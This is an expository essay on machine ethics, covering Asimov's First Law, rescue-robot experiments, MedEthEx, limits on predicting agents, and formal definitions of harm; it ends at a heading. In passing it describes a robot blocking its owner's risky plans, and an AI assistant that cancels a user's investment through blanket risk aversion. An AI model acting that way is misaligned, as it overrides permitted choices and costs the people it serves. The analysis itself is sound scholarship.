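# Machine ethics: building artificial agents that avoid harm and distribute well-being and harm fairly

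## What machine ethics tries to build

Machine ethics is the project of designing computers and robots whose own choices are morally acceptable. It is a branch of the ethics of artificial intelligence and combines computer science with moral philosophy. Some researchers call it machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. The literature ranges from essays on how a machine should behave to working prototypes. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 systems that had been built or described in enough detail for others to build.

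The older field of computer ethics studies what people do with computers, such as whether a company may keep its customers' data or who owns a copied file. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, describe machine ethics as extending this inquiry to what the machines themselves do. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes computer ethics, which treats the machine as an object that people use, from machine ethics, which treats it as a subject that acts. If ethics is only for users, they alone must prevent misuse, but a machine that acts while nobody is watching needs some of that ethics built in.

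Machine ethics also differs from the statistical fairness tests that engineers run on hiring or lending models. These tests grew out of cases like the recruitment system that Amazon dropped in 2017 because, as Müller recounts, it discriminated against women, presumably after learning from the company's past hiring. A typical test compares groups, and the simplest compares their approval rates. A bank's model passes it by approving 60% of the men and 60% of the women who apply for a loan, regardless of whether a rejected applicant loses a holiday or a home. An agent that has to distribute harm must take into account what each person stands to gain or lose under each option. It also has to handle cases where only three people are involved and there are no rates to compare.

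### Four kinds of agent

James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), offers a classification that most of the field has adopted.

- An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose operation does people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time qualifies.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety, in its design. Moor's example is the device that warns pilots when the ground is close.
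- An *explicit ethical agent* picks out the ethically relevant information in a situation, works out what it should do, and finds a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories are of this kind.
- A *full ethical agent* can do the same and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

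Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full agents may never exist and to stop at implicit ones is "to be content with too little". The border between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp, though. Moor (2007) conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference may sometimes be one of degree. A driverless car whose route planner includes a number for the danger to pedestrians is near that border. The classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

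Machine ethics tries to build what are usually called *artificial moral agents*, machines designed so that moral considerations help determine what they do. The term does not imply that such a machine is conscious or can sensibly be blamed. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) describes the goal as agents that act *as if* they were moral agents.

Müller finds this unsatisfying. On a weak reading, he argues, "having an ethics" shrinks to something that nobody would normally call by that name, and on a strong reading there are at present no such machines. Moor's reply to this kind of worry is that a chess program has neither consciousness nor free will and plays good chess anyway, because it gets the right information and processes it well. Müller has a point about the word. But the person in the road lives or dies by what the car does, whatever one calls the thing that steers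 it, and the weak reading is enough to raise every question about harm and its distribution. (Some critics doubt that anyone should build such agents at all, which is a separate dispute.)

### More than safety

Allen and colleagues argue that to minimise harm, an autonomous system must be aware of the harmful consequences its actions could have and choose accordingly. They start from a simpler kind of failure, comparing a robot that short-circuits to a toaster that catches fire. Nobody blames the toaster, and perhaps nobody should blame a complex machine that causes harm in ignorance, but that does little to protect the people it might hurt. They want artificial moral agents to respect privacy, uphold shared ethical standards, protect civil rights and individual liberty, and further the welfare of others.

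Only part of that list is about safety. One of their examples is whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if this delays the work it is doing for its owner. That question remains even if the robot is working perfectly.

In *Machine Ethics* (2011), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe machine ethics as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas they meet, so that they behave responsibly "through their own ethical decision making". This is more demanding than the first formulation in one respect, because the machine must be able to work out the answer itself. Under the first formulation, a machine could satisfy appropriate norms just because its designer had anticipated every situation.

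### Asimov's First Law

The best-known attempt to write principles for machines comes from fiction. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, and the Third requires it to protect itself. The First Law overrides the Second, and both override the Third.

Moor points out that the First Law, taken literally, might oblige robots to roam the world looking for harm to prevent, and that a robot assistant might block many of its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Philosophers also disagree about what harm is. Even without these problems, the law would fail in an ordinary situation where two people are in danger and the robot can reach only one.

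The roboticist Alan Winfield tested a rule modelled on Asimov's First Law using robots the size of hockey pucks. If a robot standing in for a human was about to fall into a hole, another robot had to move into its path. The rescuer succeeded every time when one robot was in danger. When two were in danger at once, according to Newsy's *Do Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Hold Up 75 Years Later?*, it failed to choose between them and did nothing in about 40 percent of trials.

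A better programmer could surely have stopped the dithering, but only by adding something to the rule. Saving either person breaks the First Law once, because the other comes to harm, and doing nothing breaks it twice. Counting violations therefore rules out doing nothing but leaves a tie between the two rescues. Whatever breaks the tie (save the nearest, save the youngest, toss a coin) is a principle about who should bear the harm, and the First Law contains no such principle.

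In the film *I, Robot*, two cars plunge into water, and a robot rescues the character Del Spooner instead of a child, although he is shouting at it to save her. The robot puts his chance of survival at 45 percent and hers at 11. The Daily Beast's *Can Robots Make Moral Decisions?* uses the scene to ask whether a human would have made the same choice. Rescuing Spooner saves 0.45 of a life on average, rescuing the child saves 0.11, and tossing a coin to choose between them would save 0.28. Someone who thinks that the child has the stronger claim, or that both deserved some chance, will object to the robot's choice even if they accept these numbers.

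### Three ways to build one

Allen, Smit and Wallach sorted the design methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and later surveys have built on their division.

**Top-down** design starts from an ethical theory, which programmers write into the software as rules for ranking options. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a very pure example, a program called JEREMY. It implements Jeremy Bentham's view that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. The user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. Suppose an action is very likely to make one person miserable (−2 × 0.8 = −1.6) and somewhat likely to please four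 others a little (4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2). The total is 0.4, so JEREMY recommends the action over an alternative that affects nobody. Anderson and colleagues abandoned the theory because sums of this kind can justify killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject.

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* favours these approaches because they make a machine's behaviour easier to predict and its decisions easier to scrutinise. Allen and colleagues object that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that no computer could add up all of an action's consequences, because they continue without limit. They also warn that a machine built on constraints has only a "bounded morality", meaning that it behaves inoffensively as long as its designers predicted the situation.

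**Bottom-up** design leaves out the theory and lets the machine learn good conduct from cases, as a child does. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die that he had labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It then gave plausible answers about cases it had not seen, but could not give reasons for them. Allen and colleagues think a developmental approach might be the most practicable, but note that the same process is not very reliable at producing moral human beings.

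In a **hybrid** design, people set some of the ethics in advance and the machine learns the rest. Usually, people choose the values and the machine learns from examples how to weigh them.

### MedEthEx

MedEthEx, also by Anderson and colleagues, is a small hybrid system that advises health workers on one dilemma. When a competent adult patient has refused a treatment, the health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

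The top-down part is a list of three duties from medical ethics: to avoid harm (nonmaleficence), to do good (beneficence) and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning that one should fulfil it unless a stronger duty overrides it. The theory does not include a method for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, so MedEthEx learns one. For each of the two actions, a user scores how far it satisfies or violates each duty, from 2 to −2. An ethicist supplies the correct answer for a few training cases. The program then uses inductive logic programming to search for a logical rule that fits all of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones.

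There were four training cases. The numbers below show how far each duty favours trying again over accepting the refusal.

| The patient refuses | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| a drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
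| chemotherapy that would add a few months, in the false belief that the cancer is gone | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

From these the program arrived at a rule that the refusal should be challenged if it is not fully autonomous *and* accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. Harm counts for more than lost benefit, since any amount of harm meets the second condition. Under this rule, a fully autonomous refusal always stands, even when the patient will die.

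The rule gave the right answer in the 14 cases that the program had not seen. This is a modest result because the whole dilemma has only 18 cases (three degrees of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy). In nine of them the refusal is fully autonomous and the health worker should accept it. Of the other nine, the rule recommends trying again in seven. MedEthEx does show that a machine can use a handful of verdicts to derive a principle that people can read and argue with. Anderson and colleagues say plainly that this requires the experts to agree on the verdicts first.

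MedEthEx also has only one patient, so it balances several duties to the same person and never has to divide benefits or burdens between people. The medical principles it draws on include a fourth, justice, which governs that division, but Anderson and colleagues left it for future work and were unsure how far bioethicists would agree about it. METHAD, a later medical advice program, starts from the same four principles but represents a case as a network of causally linked factors.

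### The question in late 2026

In 2006 Allen and colleagues were writing about driverless trains, and in 2009 Moor still called a sophisticated explicit ethical robot "futuristic". By late 2026 driverless cars carry passengers through city traffic, and language-model agents do long stretches of work without a person approving each step. These agents are programs in which a model trained on text plans a task and carries it out with software tools. Both kinds of machine routinely divide things between people. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to the oncoming lane, and an agent that fills a clinic's calendar decides who waits. Müller doubts that a driverless car will ever face a real trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. He may well be right, but a car passing a cyclist still divides risk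 between the cyclist and oncoming drivers, even if nobody ever has to die. On a larger scale, Moor suggested that after Hurricane Katrina a machine might have distributed aid more competently and with less bias than the officials did. The machine would have had to decide whom to help first.

The argument for giving such machines a principle of distribution consists of three claims:

1. People can build artificial moral agents.
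2. The designers of these agents cannot foresee what they will choose in every situation.
3. The agents therefore need a principle for sharing out well-being and harm, as well as an aim of reducing harm.

The "therefore" needs a further premise. The second claim is necessary, because if designers could foresee every case, they could decide each division of harm themselves and write in the answers. But it is not sufficient, because an agent that always minimized total harm would also have an answer for unforeseen cases. The third claim holds only if that answer is sometimes wrong.

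## Why designers cannot foresee what an agent will choose

Designers may know an artificial moral agent's aims and usual conduct very well and still be unable to predict, in every situation, whom it will help first or put at risk. Similarly, the designers of a chess program know that it will make legal moves and try to win, but they don't know what it will play on the thirtieth move of a future game.

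This claim rests on four difficulties that people often confuse. There are too many possible situations to list. Principles that look sound individually can combine in ways their author did not foresee. A machine that has learned its behaviour contains no written description of it that anyone could consult. Some general questions about programs are also undecidable, meaning that no method answers them correctly in every case. Undecidability probably matters least in practice, although it sounds the most damning.

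### Too many situations

Even a toy world has more situations than anyone can list. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested simulated rescue vehicles on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five victims. There are about 83 billion ways to place five victims on 400 squares, even without the hazard zones. Designers therefore group situations and write one answer for each group, such as every case in which a second victim lies near the route. Most engineering does this, and it usually works well, but the machine then has to recognise that the case in front of it belongs to the group.

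Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, ran into this problem on the freeway. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and there had been a separate incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). A widely shared video showed a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after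 California ban*, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets.

Roadworks are common, and Waymo's engineers had good reason to think about them, because similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps. The DMV noted that the pattern persisted anyway, so knowing about the general hazard did not stop the cars from driving into particular roadworks. A better moral principle would probably not have helped, because a car that gives enormous weight to road workers' lives can still drive towards them if it has not recognised the closure.

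### Principles that combine badly

An agent can behave in ways its designers did not intend even when they wrote every rule themselves. The robot that Alan Winfield's team used to test a version of Asimov's First Law is a good example because its design is simple enough to understand completely.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave the rescuer a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself, the other robots and the arena. Twice a second, the engine simulated each of about 30 possible next moves ten seconds ahead. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres and had a "hole" 60 centimetres square that existed only in software. The robots standing in for humans could not sense the hole and drove straight at it. They had ordinary collision avoidance, so the rescuer could save one by getting in its way and making it swerve.

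To explain the rule, Winfield and colleagues score danger as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall. If the rescuer stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the human scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the human and both score 4. When the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot looks after itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves the human least unsafe, which here means turning right. (The physical robots ran on a weighted sum of distances and dangers that had much the same effect.)

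The robot always avoided the hole when it was alone, and always rescued the human stand-in when there was only one. The team then added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first, and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

In those 14 runs it had time to save one. It set off towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other, turned towards that one instead, and reached neither in time. (Newsy reported that it did nothing in such runs, but in fact it was busy throughout.)

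Both parts of the design are reasonable, since a rescuer should go where the danger is and use the latest information. To stay up to date, the engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of its previous choice. Restarting helped when there was one victim, because it corrected errors in the simulation, but with two victims it let the robot keep changing course. Even the successes depended partly on luck, because small differences in starting time and position meant that the engine sometimes detected one danger before the other.

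The team set up a dilemma on purpose. They also chose not to give the robot a tie-breaking rule, because they thought choosing one was a matter for ethics, not engineering. The robot's behaviour without such a rule surprised them.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues gave their rescue vehicles fuller principles. In each of 1,000 random scenarios, a user assigns the vehicle one victim, and on the way it may come across others whom nobody assigned to it. It can carry two people, and it must reach each victim within 45 units of time. The team compared five designs:

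- The *amoral* agent simply carries out the assignment.
- The *utilitarian* agent also picks up other victims whenever this raises its score.
- The *deontic* agent, which follows duties and prohibitions, sticks to the assignment but keeps out of hazard zones.
- The *utilitarian-deontic* agent picks up other victims and keeps out of hazard zones.
- The *dutiful* agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

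In the version of the experiment where hazard zones were forbidden but added no time, the utilitarian-deontic agent completed the assigned rescue less often than agents that followed either principle alone, which a designer might not expect. It succeeded in only 50.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the utilitarian agent and 81.1% for the deontic agent. The dutiful agent also succeeded in 81.1%, and it rescued more people in total, averaging 1.54 per scenario against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent.

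Much of the trouble comes from the agent's score, which adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death and 1 for each unit of time. The agent compares its score now with its score just after the pick-up, so a victim three squares away is worth 47 points (50 for boarding minus 3 for time). If the assigned victim dies later because of the detour, the comparison doesn't include that death. The problem is more the agent's short-sightedness than its utilitarianism, and a utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would presumably leave fewer assigned victims behind.

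The ban on hazard zones also had odd effects. When each hazard square added five units of time, the deontic agent completed more assignments than the amoral one (81.3% against 72.6%), because going around the squares was often quicker. When the squares added no time, the amoral agent completed every assignment, and the deontic agent failed in 189 of the 1,000 scenarios. A designer could not have predicted from the wording of the ban alone whether it would lead the agent to save people or abandon them.

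### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A person can at least read the rescue vehicles' rules. A machine that learns from examples stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and its designers find out what it does mostly by watching it. How well can they predict its choices from what they have seen?

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this under generous assumptions. The agent always takes the action that it expects to work best, and its expectations are correct in the environment where people have observed it. Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The observers then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had. Two different internal models fit everything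 that the observers have seen:

| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% |

The system will go on prescribing B if it contains the first model and switch to A if it contains the second. Designers cannot tell from its record which model it contains, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to either treatment at the new blood pressure.

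The record still limits the possibilities. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at the new level, B worked for everyone and A worked for half. In the worst case for B, the other 60% would all fail on B and recover on A, so B would work for 40% of all patients and A for 80%. In the best case, the other 60% would all recover on B and fail on A, so B would work for 100% and A for 20%. B's advantage in the system's calculation therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Because this range includes zero, the observers cannot rule out either choice.

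Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition under which an observer can rule out at least one of an agent's choices. Observing the agent in several environments makes this easier. But if circumstances change in a way that nobody can specify, no record of the agent's behaviour lets an observer rule out any choice.

They also consider fairness, counting an agent as fair to a person if, by the agent's own model, that person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. With well-being on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible gap between the person's actual and hypothetical well-being always spans a range of width 1 that includes zero. So no amount of observation can establish that an agent intends to be unfair in this sense, or that it is even close to being fair. These limits apply to evidence from behaviour alone, and someone who could inspect the agent's internal model might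 do much better.

One can test whether a learned outlook carries over to new cases. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, started with a small language model that had learned only to be helpful and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They wrote four "constitutions", or statements of ethical principles. The consequentialist constitution bases every judgment on outcomes, the deontological one on duties, and the virtue-based one on traits such as honesty and justice. The fourth, called "subordinate", instructs the model to defer to humans. For each constitution, they trained copies of the model on 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. Some copies got safety examples of every kind, while others got safety examples only about harassment or only about illegal acts.

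Training on harassment alone generalized surprisingly well. Even the worst of the copies trained this way had a harmful-response rate about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's. But the ranking of the constitutions changed. The virtue-based copy was the safest after broad training, with the consequentialist and deontological copies tied for second. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist copy was significantly safer than the others. A company that chose a constitution by its results on familiar cases could therefore pick the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

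Del Pinal and colleagues also asked the copies about 360 statements of ethical belief. After narrow training, the consequentialist copies still leaned towards utilitarian statements and the deontological copies towards statements about duty, so they had learned more than a general habit of refusing. The subordinate outlook carried over less well. One narrowly trained subordinate copy endorsed both maximising the happiness of as many people as possible and duties that hold regardless of the consequences. It would be risky to read too much into these answers, because endorsing a statement is very different from acting on it, and the model was tiny by 2026 standards.

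### What undecidability proves

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt or run for ever. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), whose work Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, takes as a starting point, used this to argue that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general. The core of such an argument is short:

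1. Suppose that someone has a checker that takes any program and always answers correctly whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program whose halting is in doubt. Write a second program that runs the first in a sealed simulation and then, if the first one halts, harms somebody.
3. The second program harms people if and only if the first one halts, so the checker's answer about harm also settles the question about halting.
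4. Turing proved that nothing can settle that question for every program. The checker therefore cannot exist.

This proves that no single checker gives the right answer about every possible program, but it does not rule out checking any particular one. For example, a person can read a program that prints the date and stops, and establish that it harms nobody. The proof also allows for a checker that is correct whenever it gives a verdict but sometimes returns "don't know". Engineers do not have to deal with arbitrary programs, because they choose which ones to build and can refuse to release any they are unable to check.

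Fox concludes that Rice's theorem, a broader result that people sometimes cite, does not in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. The theorem covers any property of the input–output function a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. It implies that no method can decide for every program whether it has such a property. But not every trait of a machine is a property of this kind. For example, one can decide whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input by running it for a thousand steps.

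Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so checking a real machine this way is impractical even though it is logically possible.

### Fences and proofs

The oldest response to this unpredictability is to limit the situations a machine can meet. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues cite automated trains and factory arms, which work in strictly controlled spaces, and robotic floor cleaners, which can do very little. California's order to Waymo takes the same approach and stays in force until the company shows that its corrections work.

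Such restrictions make a machine less useful. Waymo's passengers lose their freeway trips, and some of those trips presumably move to city streets, which have more pedestrians and also have roadworks. As Fisher and colleagues note, the traditional precautions often stop working once a machine has to share its space with people.

A second reply is to prove that the machine will behave well. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the rescue robot as a program on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two humans, each of whom had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They used a model checker, which is software that works through every possible run of a program, to prove that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell in, because sometimes one did. But they proved, for each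 human, that whenever the robot registered that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person did not fall in.

The calculated probability of falling into the hole was zero for the first human and 72% for the second. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, the safe square nearest to its goal, and from there the hole lay between it and the second human. Nobody had decided to sacrifice that person. The ethical part of the program ranked humans above robots but did not rank one human above another, so the robot's choice of route determined which human was at risk.

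Verification exposed this result, which is striking for a robot with proven properties. Dennis and colleagues also checked the consequence engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, for a total of 65,536 cases. It selected an action that let a human fall only when every other action would do so too. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that many theories, especially consequentialist ones, rank options and so often supply a "least worst" property of this kind to verify.

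Dennis and colleagues had to simplify a physical arena into 25 squares to get a finite number of states, and a proof about the squares does not carry over to the arena. Their engine also depends on the quality of its simulator and on priorities that someone else has to supply. If those priorities are bad, an engine proven to follow them will behave badly.

### Principles and judgement

General principles apply even to cases nobody thought of, and they are in principle open to proof. The first difficulty is that somebody has to state them precisely. Fisher and colleagues say that no complete formalisation of common-sense morality exists, and they ask what a machine should do if it can either spare one person a grave harm or spare several people a lesser one. The rescue vehicles show that the details of implementation matter as much as the principle. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues would also have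 to write new repair rules, the instructions for departing from a task, before their agents could work in any other field.

Applying a principle also takes computing power. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that an agent with limited resources must choose between tracking more people and interactions and following consequences further. In their model, an agent can save effort by grouping people, but it must then treat everyone in the group identically. A relief agent that handled a village as one unit could not send insulin only to the one diabetic who lives there. Two agents with the same principle but different computing power may therefore distribute help differently, so designers also have to foresee how these limits will affect an agent's choices.

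The remaining reply is to train the agent's judgement and rely on it in cases the rules don't cover. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, moved in this direction when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. The update also retires much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement where they have no instructions, and it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. The models must still stay within firm boundaries and under human oversight.

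Training avoids the need for a complete moral theory, but according to Fisher and colleagues it is slow, expensive and prone to error, and the machine, like Guarini's network, may be unable to give reasons. Training also depends on verdicts that people agree on, which can be hard to get. When Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists to judge the decisions of a later system, GenEth, agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. The most contested decisions were about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx had handled.

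Judgement is harder to check than obedience to a rule. Anyone can test whether a model follows a specific instruction, but it is much less clear what would count as passing a test of care. Harm minimisation looks easier to test, but if total harm is not all that matters, a model that has to choose which of two people to harm will need another criterion. Good behaviour under familiar conditions also doesn't show what a model will do under new ones, where its judgement is needed.

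## What counts as harm, and what avoiding it requires

A machine that has to minimise harm must be able to recognise it. Most philosophers start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist and breaks her leg harms her, because her leg would not have been broken without the collision.

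This works well in ordinary cases but badly in some unusual ones. In 2012 the philosopher Ben Bradley described several of the unusual cases, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. Engineers would find this advice hard to follow. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) points out that the proposal for the European Union's AI Act referred to harm more than 25 times, and that machines lack the informal understanding people rely on when a definition fails.

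### Where the simple comparison fails

Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, and the simple account implies that it did not harm him. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage. In a military version from Beckers and colleagues, a drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when nearby rebels were about to kill everyone in it. An agent using the simple account would record no harm, and would treat killing anyone who was about to die as permissible.

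The account also counts too much as harm. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them. But hardly anyone would say that Batman harmed Robin, since he only failed to benefit him.

Whether an act counts as harm depends largely on the baseline it is compared with. A customer who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The parties may also disagree about the baseline. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the system's result with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital says that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, and that its result should be compared with others the same policy could have produced.

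### Harm in a causal model

Beckers and colleagues repair the account with a better test of causation and a *default utility*, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Both belong to a causal model, a list of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. In Batman's case, his heart stops if he has the heart attack. The cannonball kills him if it hits him while his heart is still beating. He dies if either happens.

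Their definition gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Here, an action "caused" an outcome if three conditions hold. First, both the action and the outcome actually happened. Second, for some set of facts (possibly empty), keeping those facts as they actually were and switching to the alternative action would lead to the better outcome. Third, the cause contains no superfluous parts. When the set of facts is empty, the second condition is the familiar test of whether the outcome would have happened but for the action.

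The heart attack caused Batman's death because, if we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. Being dead is also worse than the default of being alive, so the heart attack harmed him. Robin's case meets the causal condition, but his lack of golf clubs is no worse than the default, because nobody owed him any. If he were a professional golfer's caddie who received a new set every season, the default would be higher, and not receiving one would harm him.

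*Strict harm* also requires that the person do no better than they would have done under the alternative, with nothing held fixed. Beckers and colleagues apply this condition to a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car in its lane. Bob, the driver, would need ten seconds to take over, but the car would crash in eight. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the crash would have. His outcome scores 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car.

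The swerve harmed Bob because, if one holds fixed that he did not hit the other car, he would have scored 1 without it. But it did not strictly harm him, because in reality he would have scored 0 without it. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the model leaves out the option of alerting him, and that he would have steered round the obstacle if the car had done so. If that option belongs in the model and he is right about his driving, the swerve strictly harmed him. The definition does not settle who is right, but it shows that the disagreement is about which options to include.

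### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, stay closer to the simple comparison and turn it into a measure. They choose a default *action* instead of a default utility. The expected harm of an action *a* is

harm(*a*) = average of max(0, utility under the default action − utility under *a*)

where the average is over everything that might be true of the person. The "max" means that only losses count. Expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

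Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. If the allergy is independent of a patient's natural resistance to the disease, 100 patients divide as follows.

| Number of patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
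|---|---|---|
| would have died untreated, and recover | 30 | 40 |
| would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| would have lived untreated, and die | 0 | 10 |
| **Total who survive** | **80** | **80** |

The expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2 when the default action is "no treatment". According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

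An agent that maximises expected outcomes is indifferent between treatments 1 and 2. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's advantage over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). Because the agent maximises only this difference, it will accept any amount of extra harm that comes with equal extra benefit.

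Survival rates alone cannot show how many patients treatment 2 harms, however much data we collect. Twenty in every hundred patients die after the treatment, and the rates are consistent with the possibility that all of those twenty would have lived without it, or that none would. Finding the number requires a causal model of why patients die. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour puts bounds on how much harm the agent believes it is causing, but generally does not reveal the exact amount.

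Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 still scores 0.8 and treatment 2 drops to 0.7. They applied this method to trial data for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose was 17.3 mg. They estimate that a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while losing only 2% of the effect.

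Deducting points for deaths after treatment 2 would work only until the facts changed. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any score based only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, some change in how outcomes come about will make the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The theorem gives no estimate of how likely such a change is.

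General caution is no substitute either. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can leave the investment alone, scale it up or down, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel and return her $80. The assistant has a standard kind of risk aversion, which subtracts 0.004 times the variance from the expected return. Leaving the money alone then scores 60, scaling scores at most 62.5, the clever trade scores 70, and cancelling scores 80. So the assistant cancels, which costs Alice $20 on average, and passes up the certain $10. It treats losses caused by the market the same as losses caused by its own actions. An assistant with a strong enough aversion to harm would make the trade.

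### The quarrel over defaults

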